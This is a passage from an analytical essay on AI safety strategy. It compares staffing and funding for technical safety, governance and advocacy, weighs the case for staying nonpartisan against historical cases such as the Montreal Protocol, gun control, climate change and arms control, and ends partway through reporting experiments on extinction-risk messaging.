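McAleese (September 2025) estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work, meaning policy, governance and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. McAleese listed the organizations he knew of, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn and published work, and then made an intuitive guess for each.

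Few of the 500 are campaigners. The 500 include 50 people at the European AI Office, which is a regulator, and 40 at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which mostly does research. The nine organizations that McAleese classifies as advocacy, including PauseAI and ControlAI, have 79 people in total.

The table applies the k/R formula to these figures. The last column shows how many times larger k must be for technical work than for the comparison group before the next technical researcher does more good than the next person in that group.

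| Comparison group | Technical staff | Staff in comparison group | Required ratio of k |
|---|---|---|---|
| All non-technical work, 2022 | 300 | 100 | 3 |
| All non-technical work, 2025 | 600 | 500 | 1.2 |
| Advocacy organizations, 2025 | 600 | 79 | 7.6 |

A defender who thinks technical research is twice as important and tractable as governance work can still prefer the next technical hire over the next governance hire. To prefer the technical hire over another advocate, the defender must think technical research has a much larger advantage over advocacy. The formula therefore gives the neglectedness reply some support against governance research but makes it hard to use against advocacy.

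The figures are rough and may contain large errors. Readers of McAleese's post were surprised that he counted only 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind. One of them noticed that he had revised his earlier figures upward throughout and inferred that he was still undercounting by 50 to 100 percent. If there were 1,200 technical researchers and the other counts were right, the required ratios for 2025 would double.

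It is also doubtful that non-technical work is catching up. Growth from 100 to 500 people in three years would be about 71 percent a year, but the trend McAleese fitted to his newer data gives about 30 percent. About half the non-technical staff in his 2025 table work at organizations founded before 2022. Much of the increase must come from people he missed in his first count.

The count also depends on the definition of the field. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for including every effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including research on bias, misinformation and privacy. That definition would add hundreds of academics whom McAleese leaves out, and technical safety would look less neglected.

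Defenders often cite a different comparison, between safety and the rest of the AI industry. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) wrote in March that everyone working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and called the investment in safety roles a rounding error next to what companies spend on making AI more powerful. One of McAleese's readers estimated that capabilities research was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year, against 21 percent for technical safety staff. These comparisons are as good a reason to want more of everyone else on McAleese's lists as to want more safety researchers, so they cannot show that technical work deserves priority over political work.

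### Money for safety and money for lobbying

Funding has grown faster than the headcounts. The entries in Manifund's digest add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Some of the money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and many entries are best guesses. Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total, though its 2026 figure also covers catastrophic risks other than AI. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts the organization's 2025 giving to all causes at just over $1 billion.

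Manifund does not divide the totals between technical and political work, but it does report that Coefficient says it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. Subtracting this from the $409 million would not show how much was left for politics, because the larger figure comes from a public database that omits some big grants. Still, $351 million is a large sum for work that defenders describe as short of resources. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) shows roughly how much one technical research group could raise in a year. By contrast, Longview, a philanthropic adviser that directs money to AI safety, described US policy advocacy as an underfunded priority in 2025.

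The industry is on the other side of many policy fights. In *Generative Influence*, written for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched US House lobbying disclosures and found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles at least once in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. The 2025 figure is about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Since one lobbyist may have many clients, they also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the 6,110 pairings, and unions, universities and advocacy groups for the rest. The count of lobbyists includes people whose disclosures mentioned AI only once in the year, so it is much looser than McAleese's count of full-time equivalents. It also misses lobbying that companies disclosed under vaguer headings.

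Washington lobbyists took in almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026). Oprysko's *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (2026) put the total for the first quarter of 2026 at more than $53 million, up 36 percent from a year earlier. Company filings show the same trend. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61 percent more than a year before, and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports $5.9 million for Meta alone. These figures exclude election spending, which Fortune (2026) put at almost $200 million by April.

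The $130 million is less than a quarter of what the funders in Manifund's digest gave to AI safety that year. The two sums are not directly comparable, because US law limits how much charities may lobby and companies have means of influence besides lobbyists. Still, the small number of safety advocates is partly due to what funders chose to support, and can hardly be due to a general lack of money.

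All this lobbying does not necessarily make AI policy too crowded to be worth an effective altruist's money or effort. MacAskill's rule of thumb might suggest that it does, since the area has already received a great deal of money and attention, but the rule assumes that everyone in a field is working toward the same end. Lobbyists often work against each other, and even the AI companies do not all want the same laws. Fortune reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills in Illinois on the liability of frontier developers.

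Suppose a campaign's chance of success equals its share of the lobbyists working on a bill. Ten advocates facing 90 opponents have a 10 percent chance, and an eleventh advocate adds about 0.9 points. Against 990 opponents, the ten have a 1 percent chance, and the eleventh adds about 0.1 points. Counting only allies would miss this difference, while counting opponents as allies would ignore that they are much of the reason for having advocates. Under these assumptions, heavy industry lobbying makes the next advocate less effective, so critics cannot cite it as proof that advocacy is the best use of the next dollar.

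### Whether the specialists exchange results

A division of labor works only if people use what the others produce. No study in this literature measures how much alignment researchers and campaigners learn from each other, but two have examined a related split between AI safety and AI ethics, which focuses more on present harms and social justice.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) measures the separation between the two fields by co-authorship, because writing a paper together shows real engagement with someone's research agenda and citations are a noisier signal. Across 6,442 papers, it finds 83.1 percent homophily, the tendency to work with people from one's own field. If the fields were equal in size and researchers chose co-authors at random, about half of collaborations would stay within a field. The separation is considerable, though any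 two specialties would show some.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) examines how AI ethics and AI safety papers treat each other's concerns. It classifies 95.4 percent of papers as disengaged, a result that is harder to excuse as specialization. Only 163 of roughly 3,500 papers engage at all, and some of those are hostile. Among AI ethics papers that refer to AI safety, 5.5 percent confront it outright, compared with 0.9 percent of safety papers that refer to ethics. Safety papers more often mention ethics without connecting it to their own work.

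Many of the papers that don't engage with the other field surely had no need to. A paper about a faster interpretability method can leave out labor law without harm. But defenders who say technical people can leave power and justice to others are relying on someone to connect the two fields, and few people do so in published research. This evidence bears only indirectly on whether alignment results reach the legislators who could use them, because social critics of AI are not the same people as political campaigners.

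### Calls to move people and money

The most direct challenge to current staffing from inside the field is a 2025 series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, by a writer from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group. The writer used public staff pages to count about 200 full-time equivalents doing research on US AI governance and about 56 doing advocacy, more than three researchers for every advocate. The series argues that this ratio is backwards. One of its posts, "Shift Resources to Advocacy Now", argues that the field has largely finished the abstract research it needed to get started.

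The argument for the ratio also concerns work that multiplies the effect of other people's work. On this view, governance research helps mainly by making advocates more effective, so it is worth little when there are hardly any advocates. Similarly, a surveyor who makes builders slightly more efficient is well worth hiring on a site with 1,000 builders, but would do more good on a site with two by helping them build.

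This argument is good for research that refines proposals advocates are already making, but weaker for research that advocates cannot do without. Fifty advocates who lack a workable proposal need one just as much as 5,000 would, and finding it takes the same effort. The series replies that good proposals already exist and that waiting for better ones is dangerous. One existing proposal would require developers to get a second opinion from an auditor, insurer or regulator before they deploy a billion-dollar model.

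Its author had an interest in the conclusion. The first post was partly a fundraiser, and most institutional funders of AI safety had turned the group down. Those refusals might show that funders neglect advocacy, or only that they had doubts about this group. The headcount also leaves out technical alignment researchers, so the series supports turning governance researchers into advocates but leaves open whether the next alignment researcher should become one too.

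*Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (Ngo, 2025) calls instead for more study of large social and political forces, grounded in history. Ngo divides the history of effective altruism and AI safety into a period of working out ideas, a period of building organizations, and the present, in which the movement influences national politics. He argues that in the earlier periods a failed project mostly wasted its own money, but a movement that shapes regulation can do great harm. He thinks environmentalism did so by blocking nuclear power, and he fears that AI safety might speed up the race to build AI or concentrate power over it in too few hands.

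Ngo presented the claims about environmentalism as deliberately provocative, and they are far from settled. But the possibility of harm matters to the neglectedness formula because k can be negative. If the next political campaign would do more harm than good, the small number of campaigners is no reason to start it. Ngo wants more analysis before the movement acts at scale, whereas according to the activist series, the time for analysis has mostly passed. Ngo's advice is also hard to turn into a budget. The first commenter agreed with much of the post but objected that his recommendation to be virtuous does not tell anyone what to do.

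By 2026 the shortage was partly of organizations that could spend the money well. Anton Leicht describes only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups in Washington, most of which think alike about tactics. He warns that a large influx of money into so few groups would rouse opponents and could make the whole issue toxic. This limits the k/R rule in practice, because a field of 79 people may get a high return from an eightieth person but a poor one from the next $100 million. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that the field may only be able to get what it wants with a broader base of supporters, which a funder cannot simply hire.

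Some of the field's own institutions have already moved toward political work. 80,000 Hours, which published Wiblin's defense of effective altruism in 2015, has a career guide called *AI safety advocacy* that covers building coalitions, organizing supporters and persuading the public. This supports the claim that EA principles allow political work. It also means the neglectedness argument supports technical prioritization less than it did when there were three technical researchers for every person in policy.

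### What automated researchers change

All these counts include only people, but AI agents may take over part of the research. They would most likely start with well-specified tasks, such as reducing how often a model deceives its users when a test already measures this.

For this kind of task, R should include the agents' work. Suppose 600 researchers have agents doing the work of another 1,800. The field's effective size is then 2,400, and one more person doing the same work adds a quarter of what we would estimate from the headcount alone. Agents also raise the value of political work if adoption is the weaker factor. In the earlier example, if agents raised the chance of a working method from 0.6 to 0.9, a five-point increase in adoption would be worth 0.045 instead of 0.03.

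But such a task starts with a failure that people can already describe and measure. Someone still has to discover failures that nobody has described, design tests for them, and find out whether a better score means the model is safer or has only learned to pass the test. If agents do everything else well, these steps become more valuable because all the automated work depends on them.

Agents could also help campaigners by drafting bills or tracking amendments. A legislator's trust in someone who has been right before seems harder to automate. If so, automation would shift the need for people away from the technical research that is easiest to count and toward advocacy and the least well-specified parts of alignment.

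## The case for staying nonpartisan and its historical comparisons

If the field is to have more advocates, they have to decide how to deal with political parties. Existential-risk researchers and effective altruists mostly advise them to stay nonpartisan, for reasons that run roughly as follows:

1. When one party makes an issue its own, the other party comes to oppose it.
2. Policy that one party opposes usually fails to pass, or does not last.
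3. Advocates can do a lot to keep an issue from becoming one party's property, by watching how they behave and how they describe it.
4. So they should.

People follow this advice to different degrees. Some only refuse to join or endorse a party. Others also stay out of culture-war disputes unrelated to AI. Others avoid political language altogether and present AI safety as a technical problem, the practice critics dislike most.

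Some politicians already treat effective altruism as a partisan enemy. The Center for Reducing Suffering cites Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, who attacked the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of what he called a Silicon Valley ideology, and David Sacks, the White House AI czar, who reposted an article describing effective altruism as a left-wing movement that uses AI safety to censor conservatives. People of every party want to avoid catastrophes, but they are likely to leave a movement that seems to threaten their side.

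The claim that policy needs both parties has some merit in the United States, where most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster and treaties need two-thirds of those voting. When one party passes a law alone, the other may undo it. Democrats passed large clean-energy subsidies in 2022 without any Republican votes, and Republicans cut back many of them in 2025. But Democrats also passed the Affordable Care Act alone, in 2010, and most of it survived a Republican president and Congress who had promised to repeal it, largely because millions of people had come to depend on it for health insurance, whereas a limit on training runs would have no comparable group depending on it.

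The value of a durable law also depends on when the danger comes. Suppose, for illustration, that a bipartisan campaign has a 10 percent chance of winning a law that lasts 20 years, and a partisan campaign has a 30 percent chance of winning one that lasts four. The bipartisan campaign yields 2 expected years of protection and the partisan one 1.2. But someone who thinks the next four years will decide everything should count only those years, which reduces the bipartisan campaign's yield to 0.4 and leaves the partisan one's at 1.2. People who expect superintelligence soon therefore have less reason than climate campaigners to give up a quick victory for a durable one.

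### Whether a party's support hurts a popular cause

The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, argues that one party's support for AI safety need not turn the other party against it. He says that the public now cares about the issue and favors aggressive regulation of AI companies, and that politicians who take up a popular cause improve their own image without damaging the cause's. Under intense partisan criticism, Donald Trump retreated on two unpopular policies, tariffs and what Lovely calls the occupation of Minneapolis. When Senator Bernie Sanders came out against Flock's surveillance cameras, many right-wing social media users agreed with him while making clear that they could not stand him.

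Lovely thinks Trump may be the only person who could bring about a freeze on frontier development, and that Trump will act only if far more voters care. The people with the largest audiences are mostly partisans, so Lovely wants to recruit them. He wants right-wing groups to have money and support too. He doubts they would turn down a funder for also funding left-wing groups, unless the funder were as famous a partisan as George Soros or Charles Koch.

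Lovely's examples don't quite fit AI regulation. In the tariff and Minneapolis cases a president gave up an unpopular policy of his own, whereas AI campaigners mostly want legislators to adopt a new law that those legislators' opponents may already have asked for. Gun control is a closer comparison. In 2013 about nine in ten Americans, including most Republicans, supported background checks on all gun sales. A proposal to extend the checks got 54 votes in the Senate, four of them from Republicans, but needed 60. A common explanation is that opponents of gun control were more willing than supporters to vote on that issue alone. Lovely relies on salience as well as popularity, so his argument could still hold, but only if voters who want AI regulated will punish legislators who vote against regulation.

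### Keeping out of contested politics

Some of the reasoning behind nonpartisanship is older than the dispute about AI. In *Policy Tug-O-War* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson pictures every possible policy as a point in a space with thousands or millions of dimensions. Public debate concentrates on very few of them. The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal showed that a single dimension can explain 85 percent of the variation in US congressional votes.

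Hanson compares these few dimensions to ropes in a tug-of-war. Most people choose an end and pull, which reassures their allies but hardly moves the rope. He recommends pulling it sideways, because few people will bother to resist and few have looked for improvements in those directions, so more are left to find. On taxes, for example, he would ask whether this year's tax should depend on last year's income, rather than argue about the overall rate or the share that the rich pay. He admits that such proposals have trouble attracting support or attention, and that people who can't tell which side they favor will suspect disloyalty. In *To Oppose Polarization, Tug Sideways* he gives the same advice to pundits who want to make public debate less political. He says that occasionally siding with the other team may help, but that it can look like an attempt to realign the coalitions.

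Some AI safety proposals fit this advice. For example, a rule that companies report serious incidents to the government is mostly separate from the usual dispute about the size of government. A pause on frontier training does not fit the advice, because some of the richest companies in the world would oppose it however politely anyone described it.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote *Beware Systemic Change* (2015) in reply to critics of effective altruism, including Srinivasan. He separates problems that nearly everyone wants to solve, such as disease, from disputes in which people want opposite things, such as the minimum wage. Money spent on opposing sides of a dispute can cancel out. If effective altruists raise $10 million for the Democrats and $10 million for the Republicans, neither party gains an advantage over the other, and the $20 million can no longer be used to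 heal the sick.

Alexander writes this as a dialogue in which one speaker answers that effective altruists would mostly give to the same side. The other replies that it might be the wrong side, and recalls that many educated, well-meaning people in the 1920s admired the Soviet Union. Suppose backing the right side does V units of good and backing the wrong side does V units of harm. A donor who chooses correctly with probability p then does (2p − 1)V units of good on average, which is a fifth of V at 60 percent accuracy and zero at 50 percent. If V is large enough, the donor may still do more good than by buying bed nets, but a donor who overestimates p will also overestimate the expected good and may give to politics when bed nets would do more.

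After reading the comments, Alexander added a note that he was no longer sure about this part of the essay. He remained more confident that politics drives away potential recruits to a movement, though other considerations might outweigh that loss. He pointed out that only 7 percent of Americans fully supported open borders, so a movement that campaigned for them would put off many people who would gladly have paid for bed nets. Several people had recently threatened to leave effective altruism over whether a conference should serve meat.

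Alexander counted AI risk among the causes that nobody minded, since even people who thought it silly were happy to let others work on it. That was accurate in 2015, but it no longer fits an issue on which companies employ thousands of lobbyists. By Alexander's own distinction, much of AI safety is now a dispute between people, and anyone who avoided all such disputes could not ask for regulation.

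*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* separates "load-bearing" politics, the laws and treaties the field exists to win, from "hobby" politics, which is everything else. Its example is an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2035 and posts prolifically about zoning reform between appearances before Congress. She may be right about zoning, but people will start to wonder how real the asteroid is. The paper proposes a norm that the more public a person's role in AI safety is, the more that person should keep other causes private.

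Staying nonpartisan is sensible for a spokesperson and has few drawbacks, but it may not be necessary for everyone. One reader mentioned Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, who posts about foreign politics, child development and terminology, yet leaves no doubt that he takes climate change seriously. Another reader thought the field's aversion to the left had already done damage, because safety-minded people with some left-wing suspicion of the profit motive would have been more wary of joining AI companies.

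Nonpartisan habits can affect what people think about as well as what they say. Some effective altruists complain that newcomers see no prominent member discussing politics and conclude either that it doesn't matter or that the movement has missed something obvious. Members tend to defer to senior people, so the silence continues. Few funders will pay for research on what particular politicians are likely to do, partly because US tax law forbids charities to support candidates. The organizations that do study the question seldom share their findings. These critics believe the 2025 cuts to US foreign aid surprised most of the movement, though the cuts were probably the biggest event in global health this decade. People who stay out of election campaigns also give up a common route to jobs in the next administration.

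The same critics want most members to stay nonpartisan. But they would like some people to be openly Republican and others openly Democratic, as in many successful lobbies, so that each party hears about extinction risk from someone it already trusts. Effective altruists lean toward one side, and the critics admit they do not know how to correct the imbalance.

Caution can also distort the science. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* cites an argument by Brysse and co-authors that climate scientists may systematically understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist. An AI researcher who understated risks to keep both parties comfortable would misinform them both.

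### Expert policymaking and open politics

Effective altruists who want to keep AI safety out of party conflict have borrowed a theory from the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. In the effective altruists' retelling, a small group of agencies, committees and interest groups runs a policy area technocratically and changes it gradually, until the issue becomes partisan and changes become sudden and ideological. They conclude that experts and companies should agree on standards before that happens.

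The theory supports this conclusion less than they suppose. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, start from the fact that governments, like people, have limited attention. Congress and the president can deal with only a few prominent issues at a time, so they leave thousands of others to subsystems, communities of specialists who work out of public view. A subsystem dominated by one interest is a policy monopoly. It rests on a widely accepted "policy image", a mixture of facts and emotional appeals that makes the existing arrangement seem right, and it counteracts pressure for change much as a thermostat counteracts changes in temperature.

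Sometimes a new image of an issue attracts people who had stayed away. Their attention draws in others, and the issue moves up to Congress and the presidency, which the theory calls macropolitics. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The federal budget as a whole follows a similar pattern. In sixty categories of spending from 1947 to 2003, Baumgartner and Jones found a great many tiny annual changes, fewer moderate ones than a bell curve would predict, and more very large ones.

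Macropolitics in this sense means the attention of Congress and the president, whether or not the parties are fighting over the issue. Baumgartner and colleagues say an issue must reach that agenda before policy can change in a major way, though reaching it doesn't guarantee such a change. Campaigners who want better testing standards might do well if the issue stays within a quiet subsystem of specialists, but keeping it there would reduce the chance of a change as large as stopping companies from building superintelligence.

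The theory's best-known nuclear example, civilian power stations, complicates the case for a technical image. For years Americans associated nuclear power with economic progress and technical expertise, and that image protected a policy monopoly. The monopoly began to collapse when opponents linked nuclear power to danger and environmental damage.

This is good evidence for the depoliticization objection, because the technical image was itself a political asset for the people already in charge. An article in Resilience makes the same complaint about apolitical accounts of climate change, which leave out the oil companies that hid their own research and the 90 companies to which a 2017 study traced two-thirds of industrial emissions. An article from Victoria University of Wellington argues instead that political compromise suits disputes over who gets a new factory or a valuable fishery but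 works badly against natural threats such as pandemics. But even in a pandemic, people disagree about who should bear the burden of the response. The argument applies even less well to AI, since companies choose which systems to build.

Effective altruists who recommend expert forums and industry self-regulation before the issue reaches open politics are therefore proposing to give more power to particular groups, including the companies themselves. Those groups might write better rules than Congress would, but preferring them is a judgment about who should hold power, and calling the problem technical does not make that judgment neutral. The objection need not apply to advocates who only refuse to back a party, because they can still say that a company or a government has too much power.

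### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production. Ronald Reagan supported the treaty, and the Senate approved it 83 to 0 in 1988.

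Effective altruists who recommend a technical frame often point to the Montreal Protocol. They credit its success to clear evidence of a problem, a frame that was both technical and moral, and an industry that helped design the solution. But the evidence was less decisive than they suggest. The ban on CFC sprays came seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole, and the negotiators in Montreal agreed on cuts before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused it. Advocates also went beyond technical advice. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the US government in 1984 to force it to act.

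The industry's position probably mattered more than anybody's wording. Producers fought regulation for years. DuPont, the largest of them, came out for international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes. Some House Republicans tried to make ozone a partisan issue in 1995, when Tom DeLay proposed to repeal the American phaseout of CFCs, but by then manufacturers had invested in replacements and the attempt failed. The alliance lasted even after climate change had divided the parties. In 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27 to approve an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that limits a family of greenhouse gases. Twenty-one Republicans voted for the amendment, which American manufacturers had lobbied for.

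If a law forbids AI companies to train a model, they have nothing comparable to sell instead. They might profit from testing requirements that smaller rivals would struggle to meet, so the ozone case is a better guide to such requirements than to a pause.

### Gun control after 1977

Effective altruists also use gun control as a warning. They say it was a matter of crime prevention until 1977, and became one of party and identity after a revolt at the National Rifle Association's (NRA) annual convention in Cincinnati. Members who wanted the organization to defend gun rights threw out leaders who cared more about hunting, conservation and marksmanship.

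The convention was important, but the parties took much longer to divide over gun control. The NRA first endorsed a presidential candidate, Reagan, in 1980. As late as 1994, the House passed a ban on assault weapons by 216 votes to 214, with 38 Republicans in favor and 77 Democrats against. An issue can evidently take decades to become partisan, which gives advocates more time to build support in both parties than the story of a single convention suggests.

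Gun control probably didn't become partisan because of how its advocates described it, since almost everyone wants to prevent murder. The NRA organized the opposition by giving gun owners a reason to vote as gun owners, and then allied itself with one party. The advocates' demands may have helped it do this. Congress had passed a major gun law in 1968, and in 1974 campaigners founded the National Coalition to Ban Handguns. Gentler language about a ban would hardly have reassured handgun owners.

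Party conflict did not end gun legislation altogether. In 2022, after a gunman killed 19 children at a school in Uvalde, Texas, 15 Republican senators helped pass a modest gun law. It was the first major federal gun law in almost thirty years, and a similar delay in AI legislation would alarm people worried about the technology.

### Climate change

American opinion on climate change was not always partisan. George H. W. Bush promised action on the greenhouse effect when he ran for president in 1988, and in 1992 the Senate approved the United Nations climate treaty without serious opposition. But when the House narrowly passed a bill to cap emissions in 2009, only eight Republicans voted for it.

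*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* uses the history of climate politics to argue that a universal message doesn't keep a cause from becoming partisan, since few messages are more universal than saving the planet for our children. It gives three reasons climate became partisan. First, carbon taxes and drilling limits threatened particular industries, which spent heavily to make climate look like a left-wing obsession. Second, the proposed solutions, such as regulation and international coordination, resembled what the left already wanted. Third, activists took up one unrelated cause after another, confirming the suspicion that climate was part of a broader left-wing agenda.

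The essay gives no way to tell how much each of these contributed, and they support different advice. Discipline might have stopped activists from alienating possible allies, but it would not have made carbon taxes cheaper for oil companies. The cost of the solutions drew opposition even before the parties split. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

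Al Gore is a better example for the nonpartisan argument. He was a former Democratic vice president and presidential nominee when he became the best-known American voice on climate change, which gave Republicans who disliked him another reason to distrust the subject. But it is hard to tell how much he drove Republicans away and how much he led the side that already cared.

British history suggests that party systems and industries matter more than how campaigners frame an issue. British climate campaigners used much the same language as American ones, but in 2019 a Conservative government set a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050. The Conservatives have since turned against that policy. One reader of the essay added that almost half the prospective voters of Reform UK, a party to the Conservatives' right, favor climate action.

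### Nuclear arms control

Some effective altruists count nuclear arms control among the issues that mostly avoided domestic partisan conflict. Senate votes on the main treaties only partly support this claim.

| Treaty | President who signed it | Year of Senate vote | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Kennedy (Democrat) | 1963 | 80–19 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Nixon (Republican) | 1972 | 88–2 |
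| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Reagan (Republican) | 1988 | 93–5 |
| START I | George H. W. Bush (Republican) | 1992 | 93–6 |
| START II | George H. W. Bush (Republican) | 1996 | 87–4 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Clinton (Democrat) | 1999 | 48–51 |
| New START | Obama (Democrat) | 2010 | 71–26 |

From the 1970s on, arms control treaties signed by Republican presidents passed the Senate easily, while those signed by Democrats had a harder time. Jimmy Carter's SALT II never reached a vote because he asked the Senate to put it aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Nearly all Republican senators voted against Bill Clinton's test ban treaty. The subject was equally technical throughout, so presenting it as a technical issue cannot explain the difference. More likely, a Republican president could reassure senators who would have distrusted a similar treaty from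 a Democrat. Advocates therefore have a reason to look for champions on the right, which they can do without pretending that the issue is merely technical.

Arms control did not stay out of mass politics either. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), an interview about his book of that name, the philosopher Toby Ord recalls the 1982 protest against nuclear weapons in New York's Central Park, the largest protest in American history at the time, and says that people were protesting because humanity might end. The protest came at the height of a campaign to freeze the production of nuclear weapons, which Democrats took up and Reagan opposed. But in 1987 Reagan signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. Democratic support for arms control evidently did not prevent a Republican president from agreeing to a great deal of it, as Lovely would expect, though Mikhail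 Gorbachev's rise to power probably had more to do with the treaty than American protesters did.

Ord hopes a large movement will form around existential risk, and cites the campaigns over nuclear weapons and climate as grounds for that hope. In the same interview, he advises the few people then working on the long-term future not to argue against technological progress, because doing so would probably "annoy and alienate" their audience. The nuclear campaigners, however, did oppose a technology, or at least the making of more of it. Ord's worry may apply more to AI than to nuclear weapons, because many people use chatbots themselves.

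### How much advocates can control

Advocates' wording is not a main factor in any of these four histories. It may matter more while an issue is new, before voters know which side their party is on.

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) combined a survey of state legislators with case studies of AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022. They identify four things that can set off party conflict: how the problem is defined, what kind of law is proposed, who takes part, and which established policy area the issue becomes attached to. Supporters of a new issue have some choice of policy area, and the study calls choosing one "subsystem shopping".

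In Idaho, for instance, legislators considered a bill on algorithms that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Its Republican sponsor talked about what people come to accept when technology disguises a constitutional violation, rather than about criminal justice reform, a familiar partisan subject. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid. The bail industry, whose business the algorithms threatened, also had reasons to want regulation. The bill won unanimous support. In debates on insurance and hiring, by contrast, arguments that stressed equity divided the parties, while general concerns about shared risks had not.

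This is the best evidence here that framing can keep an issue nonpartisan, but the researchers looked only at laws that passed, so they could not observe a bill that failed because of its framing. Jacobson and colleagues also suspect that some of the agreement was "pseudo-consensus". Republicans could accept a light transparency rule because it implicitly approved the use of AI and cost companies little, while Democrats could accept the same rule as a step toward stronger ones. Agreement became harder once legislators turned to those stronger rules and companies coordinated their lobbying. Existential-risk campaigners usually want strong rules, so a neutral frame may win them both parties' votes only for measures they consider inadequate.

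Advocates may soon have less choice about which political disputes they are drawn into. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 19*, expects AI to "activate existing cleavages" and sort into partisan politics as trade and immigration did. Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025), in *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*, find that those Americans who have polarized did so across whole domains of policy, not one issue at a time. If voters come to see AI as one more question about regulating business, most of them will apply the views they already hold on regulation, whatever alignment researchers have written about other issues such as zoning.

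The left-wing reputation of AI ethics could also bring party conflict into AI safety, so some effective altruists want to stay neutral toward that field. Bristow and colleagues share the fear of repeating the divisions over climate and Covid-19, but they would rather persuade people to stop treating AI ethics and AI safety as opposing camps, because they think the distinctions between them do not hold up. Keeping a distance from AI ethics might reassure some Republicans, but it would also help preserve the division that Bristow and colleagues think causes the harm.

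Other effective altruists think that AI will become partisan as soon as enough voters care about it, whatever anyone in the field does. They want to pass what they can while few people are paying attention, whereas Lovely wants as much public attention as possible. The better approach depends largely on the policy an advocate wants. A quiet bipartisan deal could produce an incident-reporting law, but a freeze on frontier development would need far more public attention, which would bring some party conflict with it.

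## Experiments on messages about AI risk

Unlike historical cases, experiments can show how people would react if the same problem were described differently. Researchers give different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. They have tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms and which messages about AI make people want to act, but they have done much less to find out whether any of those messages divides people by political party.

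### Extinction headlines and concern about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the best test of the distraction objection. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

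Some participants read five headlines with short lead texts that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate risks or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the writing consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be if they happened.

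On a five-point scale, the extinction headlines raised AI's rated capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job loss, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how the headlines changed those ratings. An adjusted P-value is roughly the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, corrected for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

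| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | < 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

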